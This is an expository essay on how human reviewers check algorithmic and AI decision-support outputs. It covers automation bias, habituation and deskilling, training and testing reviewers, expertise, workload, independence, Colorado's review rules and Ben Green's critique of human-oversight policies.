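A trial that lasts an afternoon can't show how people will treat a system after six months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision-support tools. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour would change with repeated use. Reviewers might come to trust a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when it is reliable.

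Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects. The global effect compares people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it. The immediate effect is what happens the first time someone uses it. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user at the same moment. The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

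Suppose an office divides its reviewers into four groups at random and checks 100 decisions from each group in the sixth month.

| Use of the system | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80 |
| For the first time in month six | 88 |
| Since month one | 83 |
| Months one to five, then removed | 76 |

The immediate effect, which a one-day trial would measure, is a gain of eight correct decisions. Habituation then reduces that gain by five, so the global effect is a gain of three. The skilling effect is a loss of four, because reviewers who relied on the system for five months do worse without it than reviewers who never had it.

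Some evidence supports both losses. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people copied more of a biased system's errors as the task went on. After the researchers took the system away, these people still made more of the same errors than people who had never used it. An appeal reviewer who has worked with a system's scores for a year may therefore repeat some of its mistakes even on a file with the score removed.

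The warning in the 2026 experiment seems to have worked mainly by keeping students from becoming less cautious over time. Students with no information about accuracy followed more of the wrong recommendations as the task went on, while those who knew that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong stayed about as cautious as they had been at the start. But the task had only 85 images, and nobody knows whether one warning would still have an effect after 5,000 files. Reviewers might soon stop noticing a reminder that appears every day.

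### What an evidence-based course would contain

A course based on this evidence would spend little time on how AI works in general. An hour would probably be enough to teach reviewers about the particular system, including its known errors and how often they occur. The trainer should describe specific weaknesses, such as "the system doesn't receive the outcome of an investigation", because a reviewer can look for those in a file.

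Trainees would spend most of the remaining time practicing with complete files. In the tenant's case from Colorado, they would receive everything except the findings that cleared her, and would have to ask how the investigation ended. In the next file, the violations would be real and the prediction sound. After each decision, the trainer would explain which evidence should have settled it. A 2026 pilot for medical students, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, similarly follows a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise.

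The files should include many correct outputs, or trainees will discover that they can pass by rejecting everything. An even mix of correct and wrong outputs is reasonable for learning because trainees see plenty of errors in a short time. Later sessions should move towards the error rate that reviewers will meet at work. Trainees should also have to reach the right outcome, because the Estonian students often rejected a wrong solution and then chose another wrong one.

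For each file, the trainee would write down the strongest argument against the outcome she favours before settling on it, which takes a few minutes. The evidence for this comes from one study in which the model supplied the arguments, so the exercise is a reasonable guess rather than an established method.

Reviewers would then get feedback every few months, based on a random sample of their decisions. Each would see what share of the system's errors they caught, what share of its correct outputs they changed, and the files behind both figures. A short refresher could accompany the feedback. The organisation should also add new practice files whenever it changes the system, since reviewers who have learned to spot the old errors may miss the new ones.

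### How to test whether the course worked

Asking reviewers whether they learned anything is a poor test of training. The Estonian students with the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but then rejected more of the correct solutions. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' self-reports did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

A better test is to train half of the reviewers now, chosen at random, and the rest a few months later. Before the second group is trained, the organisation adds the same test cases to both groups' queues, some with wrong recommendations and some with correct ones. It compares how many wrong and correct recommendations each group rejects, and how often each group reaches the right outcome. If it tests only the trained reviewers, before and after the course, it can't tell whether they improved because of the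 course or because of the extra months of experience.

An office could train 19 of its 38 reviewers, then test all 38 on 20 cases the system got wrong and 20 it got right. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 19 points, the office could probably detect an increase of about 17 points in the share of errors caught. It would probably notice an improvement from 50 to 67 per cent, but could easily miss one from 50 to 57. Several offices that use the same system could pool their results to detect smaller gains. At 20 minutes a case, the 40 cases would take each reviewer about 13 hours, so it makes sense to spread them over the waiting period.

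The office should decide in advance how many additional correct outputs it will let reviewers change for each additional error they catch. Otherwise, a manager who has paid for the course will be tempted to report whichever figure improved. The office should also repeat the test six months after the training, with new errors that did not appear in the course. By then the second group will have taken the course too, so the office would need to keep a few reviewers untrained for longer, or compare reviewers who trained at different times. If the gain has disappeared, the office needs more frequent practice or a different way of organising the work.

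## How much subject knowledge does a reviewer need?

A course can teach a reviewer the known faults of a system in a few hours, but learning medicine or benefit law takes years. An organisation that wants reviewers with subject knowledge has to hire people who already have it or wait for its staff to gain it, so it helps to know which mistakes a reviewer needs that knowledge to catch.

Suppose a system recommends refusing a disability benefit to a woman with multiple sclerosis because two assessments found that she could walk 200 metres. A reviewer who knows that the illness's symptoms can come and go will ask what happened on the days between the assessments. The file doesn't cover those days, and nothing in it shows that information is missing. The reviewer also knows that a third walking test would add little, but that a letter from her neurologist about her bad days could change the outcome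 and is worth waiting for. He may also realise that her case is unusual for a system developed mainly with data on people in stable health.

A reviewer without this knowledge could read every page, see that the two assessments agree, and uphold the refusal.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Experience gives some protection against a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into the standard categories by how suspicious they looked. Each scan came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

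| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so an employer that checked only those scans could not have told a beginner from a veteran. When the suggestions were wrong, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the beginners but still misjudged over half of the scans. A medical licence, which California requires of anyone who refuses care as medically unnecessary, therefore does not guarantee that a reviewer will resist a wrong recommendation. This was a simulation, though, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats such reading experiments as a reason for further research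 rather than as proof.

Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels with and without an AI system. In some scans, the system marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. The least experienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the system, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the system. There were so few readers at each level that one experienced reader who was unusually unwilling to follow the system could have accounted for much of the difference.

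An expert can probably dismiss a false alarm more easily than she can notice an omission, because the alarm shows her where to look. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. A benefits specialist might likewise dismiss a mistaken fraud warning at once but overlook an allowance that the system left out.

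Explanations of a model's output don't seem to help experts much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

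Even a reviewer who knows the right answer may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors classified breast scans and then recommended the next step. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they had classified the scan correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow a wrong AI estimate. Similarly, a housing officer could see that a tenant's violations were trivial and still refuse to renew her lease because the risk score was high.

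### Experts doing their usual work

Most experiments on automation bias have tested people on tasks they would never do in their jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of decision-support systems. Nine found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine had also done so, but their evidence of bias was much weaker than in the other studies.

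Much of the stronger evidence came from online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. They judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend, in which they had no expertise or stake. Two other studies used experts, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work like labelling articles by topic. These experts also showed the bias.

Ziadeh and Knoche think a lack of incentive may explain much of the difference. If so, a knowledgeable reviewer who no longer cares about the outcome might do no better than an online worker. The survey can't separate knowledge from motivation, because the experts at their usual work had both. It also counts studies without weighing their size, and 13 studies are not many. Still, the pattern suggests experiments with students and volunteers, including most of the training trials, may overstate how easily an experienced caseworker would follow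 a wrong score.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Pennsylvania showed how experienced people respond to wrong scores in real cases. Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

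The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where a family did have a history. Some of the scores workers saw had therefore been too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

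Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it gave that label by mistake. The difference suggests that they noticed some of the errors, but they still followed most of the mistaken labels. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since the caller could have described something worrying that was not in any record. Below the top scores, overestimates had little effect on workers' decisions. A score that is too high is harder to catch than one that is too low, because the worker has to conclude that nothing in the file justifies it, whereas an alarming fact is easy to notice.

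The workers could open the same records from which the tool calculated its score, and the correct family history was still there. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, though they couldn't test whether either did. They also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, the county's good result depended partly on experience that newer workers won't have.

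### Why only some judges improve on an algorithm

Judges have plenty of subject knowledge, but they differ in how well they use it. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores, including a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which found that only some of the judges made better decisions than the algorithm.

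To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict misconduct. Both groups had these details, but only the more successful judges picked out the ones that helped predict misconduct.

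Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare a judge's predictions with an algorithm's in simple notation. The algorithm's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant facts that the algorithm does not receive and *ε* for noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. A judge can do better than the algorithm because of *U* and worse because of *ε*. The functions *f* and *g* also differ, since an algorithm weighs the same facts in the same way each time.

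Judges often give too much weight to a conspicuous fact. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and that they were too lenient towards high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. In a simulation, their algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

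But real courts mostly use simpler tools, and the evidence for those is less impressive. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time and made errors about as often as judges who did not see them. An analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges alone. The New York simulation therefore does not show that every algorithm beats every judge.

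These studies give deployers a reason not to choose appeal reviewers by seniority alone. Two housing officers with twenty years' experience may both notice that a tenant was rude to the caretaker, but only one may know that this does not predict whether she will pay the rent. A test with planted errors should also include a few striking but irrelevant details, to show which reviewers can disregard them.

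An appeal also changes what the reviewer knows. When the Colorado tenant sends the findings that cleared her, the reviewer receives in writing a fact that was part of *U* and no longer has to discover it.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

If a system is right more often than the people who check it, their changes may do more harm than good. This objection became harder to dismiss in October 2026, when Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal Science comparing the company's diagnostic system with general physicians on simulated cases. The system was right in 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1 per cent for physicians who could look things up, as ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports. On 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, the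 system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent.

Giving a doctor access to a strong model doesn't necessarily close such a gap. Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4's help and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

The comparison in the Microsoft study was somewhat unfair to the doctors. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases as difficult as the published ones, as TechCrunch noted, according to Park (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24. But the system also led by more than 33 points on the emergency cases, which are a better guide to ordinary work. A general physician who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would have made the diagnoses much worse.

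But average accuracy is the wrong measure of an appeal reviewer, who sees a different mix of cases. In the training example, 4 per cent of all recommendations are wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the outcomes people appeal. Suppose a rather poor reviewer rejects half of the wrong outputs and a fifth of the correct ones, and every rejection reverses the outcome.

| | First-line review | Appeal review |
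|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before review | 960 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs changed | 192 | 120 |
| Correct after review | 788 | 680 |

The same reviewer does great damage in first-line review but is useful on appeal. Review adds more correct decisions than it removes if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *H* and *F* are again the shares of wrong and correct outputs that she rejects. If she catches half of the errors, she meets this condition only if she changes less than about 2 per cent of the correct outputs in first-line review, or 33 per cent on appeal. The objection from superior accuracy is therefore strongest against a generalist who second-guesses every recommendation.

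The two tasks differ even more when a tenant submits new evidence. A housing officer might be right only 60 per cent of the time if she had to predict which tenants would pay their rent. The Colorado tenant is asking her only to read a letter, check that it is genuine, and decide whether it removes the violations from the record. The officer could do this correctly almost every time, while a system that has never received the letter can't do it at all, however accurate it is on average.

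This reply holds only if the system cannot take in new evidence, and Microsoft's can. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system chooses questions about a patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive. A similar system could presumably ask the tenant's landlord how an investigation ended. It might handle many appeals better than a tired employee with 90 minutes. If so, Colorado's ban on AI assistance in reviews could deprive people of useful help.

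In the simulation, however, another AI system answered the questions from the original patient records. The simulation included no cases in which a patient disputed her record or the hospital had lost a page of it. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should provide better evidence. Many decisions about people still depend on much simpler tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a widely used American bail score that adds up weights for nine factors and cannot ask questions.

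### How skill fades

A reviewer's knowledge may decline if the system does most of the routine work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards, as Sánchez also reports.

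The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed, such as the workload or the kind of patient. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study, not an established effect. But the decline was large, and the doctors were experienced, not trainees who had never learned to work alone.

The AI may still be worth using. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A clinic that always uses the AI could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill, but an appeals office has less reason to, because it needs its reviewers most when the system is wrong.

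Newer staff may never develop the skill in the first place. A reviewer has to have seen a lot of ordinary cases to recognise an unusual one. If a system settles all the ordinary claims, a benefits office will eventually run out of people who learned the work by doing it, and its appeal reviewers will know only the cases that went wrong. The office could avoid this by having each new reviewer decide a few hundred routine claims without the system before hearing any appeals. At 20 minutes each, 300 claims would take 100 hours, which is a lot of time for a training exercise but little compared with years of experience.

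### Matching the knowledge to the error

The right depth of knowledge depends on what went wrong.

| Type of error | Example | Subject knowledge needed | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | The system counts another tenant's missed payments | Enough to read the original document | Any trained reviewer |
| System fault | A tenant who has always paid on time gets a very high risk score | Enough to see that the output makes no sense | A caseworker, with help from someone who knows the system |
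| Atypical case | A roofer earns most of his income in four summer months | Long experience of ordinary cases and exceptions | A specialist |
| Disputed judgement | Two doctors disagree about whether a patient can safely go home | As much as the people who made the judgement | A senior specialist, or two who decide separately |

Reviewers usually need the least subject knowledge to catch data errors, but a missing document is an exception. Before the decision, a first-line reviewer can notice that a written finding is missing only if she knows that an investigation into a violation normally ends with one. By the time an appeal reviewer sees the case, the tenant has sent the finding herself. The first-line reviewer therefore needs to know more than the appeal reviewer to catch this kind of mistake, though organisations are likely to put their most experienced people on appeals.

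Reviewers who know the subject can suspect a system fault, but explaining it takes knowledge of the system. The Allegheny workers could see that some families were in more danger than the score suggested, but they could not have known that the tool was recording zeros. Somebody has to collect such suspicions from different reviewers, because an odd score looks like bad luck until someone sees 30 of them and suspects a fault. Once an engineer has found the cause, reviewers with little experience can check the other affected cases.

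Atypical cases are the most dangerous to give to a generalist, who may not realise they are atypical. The roofer's payslips are genuine, the system has added them correctly, and his winter income really is below the bank's limit for a loan. Every check a generalist knows how to make would confirm the refusal. It would be safer to let a generalist grant such an appeal but require a specialist to look at it before anyone refuses it, at least where the person says their circumstances are unusual.

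A disputed judgement may contain no error. If two competent doctors disagree about a patient, a third who only adds her own opinion may be no more likely to be right than they are. She can still check whether the first doctor considered the relevant evidence, for example whether a doctor who wanted to send the patient home knew that the patient lives alone on the third floor. If the first doctor did consider all of it, the remaining question is how much risk is acceptable, and the organisation should have a policy on that instead of leaving it to whichever specialist reviews the case.

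An appeals office therefore doesn't need a specialist in every post. Suppose it receives 3,000 appeals a month, and a fifth of them are atypical cases or disputed judgements that take 90 minutes each. Those appeals would take 900 hours a month. If each reviewer works 120 hours a month, the office would need eight specialists among its 38 reviewers.

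## What besides training does a reviewer need?

A benefits office could hire the right specialists, train them well and still get poor reviews, because a reviewer who recognises a mistake also has to be able and willing to correct it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sterz and colleagues that effective oversight has four conditions. The reviewer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own behaviour (she isn't exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. Training mainly supplies the knowledge, while the other three depend largely on how the organisation arranges the work.

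### Time and evidence

A system's recommendation is on the screen from the start, while the evidence against it may be on page 40 of the file. A reviewer short of time will tend to skip the evidence and keep the recommendation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues gave volunteers between 10 and 25 seconds to make a prediction with a system's help. Those with more time were better at moving away from the system's wrong predictions. The task was far simpler than a tenancy dispute, but extra time probably also helps when reviews take minutes or hours.

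Reviewers need time, which employers often buy these systems to save. Staney writes that in 20 years in recruitment he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although managers did track how fast recruiters worked. Colorado's adopted rules count giving reviewers "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review as evidence in the employer's favour, so an employer that boasts of its recruiters' speed may weaken its own case.

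A reviewer also needs permission to wait for evidence. Requesting a payroll record from an employer takes five minutes, but the reply takes perhaps ten days. Colorado's 45-day deadline allows enough time for that, but a reviewer whose manager counts closed cases every Friday will be tempted to decide without the record.

The evidence also has to reach the reviewer. Under the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, a deployer doesn't have to accept additional information until a person requests a human review. The request form must then let her explain what she disputes and attach her evidence. But a deployer may use documents sent with a correction request only to judge whether the data is accurate. On a strict reading, an appeal reviewer couldn't rely on the tenant's findings if the tenant had sent them only to correct her record, so she should attach them again when she asks for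 the review.

Sometimes nobody has a document showing whether the data is correct. If a deployer got the data from somebody else and has nothing to support it, the draft treats the person's own statement that it is wrong as sufficient for a correction. Reviewers could sensibly do the same. For example, a person shouldn't lose a home because of an entry that reads "violation, March" if no letter, photograph or report supports it.

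### Authority, independence and protection

California and Colorado both expect a reviewer to have authority to change the decision, but a reviewer can formally have that authority and find it too troublesome to use. Suppose she has 24 cases a day at 20 minutes each. She can agree with the system in one click, but to disagree she has to fill in a form and get a supervisor to sign it, which takes 15 minutes. If she changes four outcomes, she loses an hour, which is enough time for three other cases. Allegheny County's hotline workers faced a similar obstacle when they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case that the tool had labelled mandatory. A second signature can be worthwhile when a mistake would be dangerous, but where wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing both matter, each choice should take about the same effort.

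Independence from the first decision-maker matters because people are reluctant to admit that they were wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), in which Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. They found that turnover among senior managers predicted how readily a bank recognised and wrote off its bad loans. New managers had no need to defend the loans, though they may also have been glad to blame their predecessors for them. An appeal reviewer who didn't make the original decision also has no need to defend it, and hopefully has less desire to blame whoever did.

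A new reviewer may still answer to the same boss. The August draft therefore requires that the reviewer "must not be subject to steering by the upper management" and that the deployer protect her from retaliation. It doesn't define steering. Managers surely need to issue general instructions, such as which documents prove a person's income. A manager's phone call about one tenant's appeal is plainly different. A rule that reviewers may reverse no more than 5 per cent of decisions falls between the two, but it ought to count as steering because it will affect many cases, even though it mentions none in particular.

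Retaliation is hard to prove because a manager can punish a troublesome reviewer without dismissing her, for example by giving her the worst shifts or letting her contract run out. A large organisation could have somebody outside the department assign cases and decide on contract renewals, and could check whether reviewers who reverse more decisions lose their contracts more often. None of this works in a letting agency with six employees, where the owner made the original decision and pays the reviewer. Paying an outsider to spend an hour or two on the review is probably the best such a company can do.

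The draft gives this protection only to people who conduct the review after an adverse outcome. A first-line reviewer who questions too many scores has just as much to fear. The Polish job-centre clerks who worried about their supervisors' reactions were first-line reviewers. So were the UnitedHealth employees whom the company, according to the patients' lawsuit, threatened to fire if they didn't follow nH Predict.

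### Targets that don't reward agreement

How carefully people check depends partly on what managers measure. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than students who weren't held accountable for anything. The researchers didn't report the same benefit for students held accountable for their speed.

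Organisations can reward reviewers for agreeing with the system without meaning to. A quota of 30 cases a day does this if agreeing is quicker than disagreeing, and so does a quality score that treats the system's output as the right answer. A target for overrides would push reviewers to disagree too often, so it is better to judge them on planted test cases.

The law can also create the wrong incentive. Crenshaw argued that Colorado's October draft did this by presuming that the output had influenced any decision that matched it. An employer would get no credit for a careful review that confirmed the score, and so would have less reason to pay for one. The objection was fair, but the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, base the presumption on whether someone reviewed the output, regardless of the decision. They no longer single out agreement for a penalty, although they still accept a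 decision that contradicts the output as evidence of independence.

### An experiment with 1,400 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decided on candidates for jobs or loans. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI system that discriminated.

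The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected the results. An organisation would therefore have gained more from replacing the discriminatory system than from asking people to oversee it.

One explanation is that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. If a system takes five points off every woman's score, a reviewer who sees a woman with 71 points has no reason to think she should have 76. Someone has to compare the scores of many men and women with similar qualifications, which requires data on all of them. Without such a comparison, reviewers who are told to look out for discrimination mostly can't detect it.

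The researchers also interviewed some participants, who said that they put their company's interests before fairness. They needed guidance on when to override a recommendation, so the result is partly about working conditions. A bank employee who suspects that a score is unfair, but has been told only to keep losses down, will probably follow the score. Instructions from the bank for such cases might change her behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

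### Judging the case before seeing the output

An organisation can also have a reviewer decide before she sees the recommendation, so that it can't shape her first reading of the file.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their minds, others had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. People using these three designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw a suggestion and an explanation, though they still followed some. The most effective designs were also the least liked. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others, so the designs may be less useful for an employer's least attentive reviewers.

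In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists do their usual work of examining X-rays, but with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

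Some of the training courses had a similar effect. They made reviewers harder to persuade in general, but not clearly better at knowing when to be persuaded. So the measure, like those courses, should do more good in appeals than in first-line review. Fogliato and colleagues' second finding also suggests a safeguard. If a reviewer wants to keep a first judgement that differs from the output, the software could send the case to a colleague before anyone writes to the applicant.

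An appeal reviewer can't be completely blind, because she knows that the person received an adverse outcome. But she can still read the tenant's letter and the primary evidence before she sees the risk score or the first decision-maker's reasons. This is harder in Colorado, where the August draft has the reviewer begin by working out whether the system malfunctioned or lacked information, which she can't do without looking at what it did. A colleague could sort the appeals and pass on only the evidence, or the reviewer could record her view of the evidence first and then look at the system.

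Colorado's presumption of influence would probably still apply if a hiring manager wrote a dated note before seeing the scores, but the note would help the employer rebut it.

### Giving reasons for agreement

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain a decision only when they change the outcome. Disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing, and nobody learns why a reviewer agreed. Colorado's draft avoids this on appeal by requiring the deployer to explain confirmations as well as reversals, but first-line review has no such rule.

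Having to give reasons helps only under certain conditions. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also matters that they don't know which answer the audience prefers, and that the audience cares how they reached theirs. A reviewer who is asked for reasons only after she clicks "approve" will invent a justification. If she knows that her manager wants approvals, she will write what the manager wants to read.

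In first-line review, giving reasons for 10,000 cases at three minutes each would take 500 hours. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, which would take 50 hours, and tell reviewers in advance that the software may pick any case. Reviewers would then have to read every file as though they might need to explain their decision. The form should ask which document settled the question and what would have changed the reviewer's mind. If it instead offered a menu with the option "output consistent with file", that would soon become the most common answer.

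### Why some reviewers grade every test again

Reviewers also need to know what their job is. Faas and colleagues held four workshops with people from psychology and computer science. Participants had a printed sample solution and 20 minutes to check an OpenAI model's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that university rules required a human to oversee the system and find possible errors, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task in future.

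Participants often checked every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The psychologists and programmers fell back on grading because they knew how to do it. But regrading every answer in under 15 seconds is not a promising way to find the system's mistakes.

Some participants instead looked for points the system had awarded unjustly, using what they had learned about its strengths and weaknesses, or concentrated on borderline cases where a point might matter most. Others picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but an office that let its reviewers do the same would leave the difficult files unread.

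The participants wanted to be told clearly what they were responsible for, to understand how the system reached its grades, to contribute meaningfully to the work, and to have contact with other reviewers and the AI. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes with research on what makes a job satisfying, including variety, autonomy and tolerable demands. These things matter as well as deadlines and evidence, because a bored reviewer who thinks her work is pointless is unlikely to notice the one bad file in 25. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

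The right approach depends on the stage of review. An appeal reviewer with 90 minutes should often redo the whole assessment, because the person has disputed that result. A first-line reviewer with thousands of files needs a rule for choosing which to study closely, such as all refusals near the threshold plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find errors that the system made with high confidence.

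### Green's argument against oversight rules

Better working conditions may not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies ask. People follow wrong outputs, override correct ones, and bring in biases of their own.

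His more original argument concerns what happens when lawmakers require oversight anyway. A public body that wants to use a doubtful system can answer critics by promising that a human will check every decision. The promise makes the system acceptable, so the body never has to show that the system is accurate or that the decision should be automated at all. An ineffective check can therefore do more harm than no check if the system would not have been approved without it.

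The check also shifts blame to the reviewer. When a clerk approves a wrong score after 15 seconds, the manager who set her pace and the vendor that built the system can both say that a trained human made the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the clerk's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the clerk takes the blame and protects people who had more control over the result.

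The record of Michigan's unemployment agency gives Green's argument some support. The agency later reversed 44 per cent of even the old fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. A later experiment by the Joint Research Centre also fits his argument well.

### Replies to Green

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check predictions before a decision. It applies less to appeals, where the person affected points to the alleged mistake and often supplies a document that the system never had. A clerk who can't predict which tenants will pay may still be able to understand a letter that clears one of them. Abolishing human review because first-line reviewers perform badly would remove the only stage at which someone would consider that letter.

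A law can also prevent a company from using the review as an excuse. Each worked example in Colorado's August draft states that a human review does not protect the company from liability under other laws. The company still has to make sure that its system used only legal information and that its original process was legal. This is a good answer to the worry about blame, at least on paper. It doesn't fully answer the worry about legitimacy, because a reviewer who confirms a refusal under a foolish but legal policy still makes the policy look as if somebody approved it.

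Green doesn't propose to remove humans either. He wants public bodies to justify a system in two stages before they adopt it. First, the body has to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Then the public, or its representatives, can examine the justification and reject the system.

A housing department could produce that evidence from 1,000 old cases in which it has established the right outcome. Its staff would decide some cases without the system and others with it, under the time limits and targets they would have in practice. Suppose that staff alone get 90 per cent right, the system alone 93 and the two together 93. The system has improved on the old process, but the reviewers have added nothing to its overall accuracy. The department shouldn't call them a safeguard without looking further, though they might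 be correcting serious errors and introducing trivial ones. If they aren't, the department can give them more time, change how they see the output, or move them to appeals.

Reviewers who know they are in a trial like this will be more careful than usual, and a short trial can't show what they will do after six months, so the department would have to repeat it. Planting errors in the ordinary queue would help with both problems. A small landlord couldn't afford any of this, but the company that sells the system could run one trial with several of its customers and publish the results.

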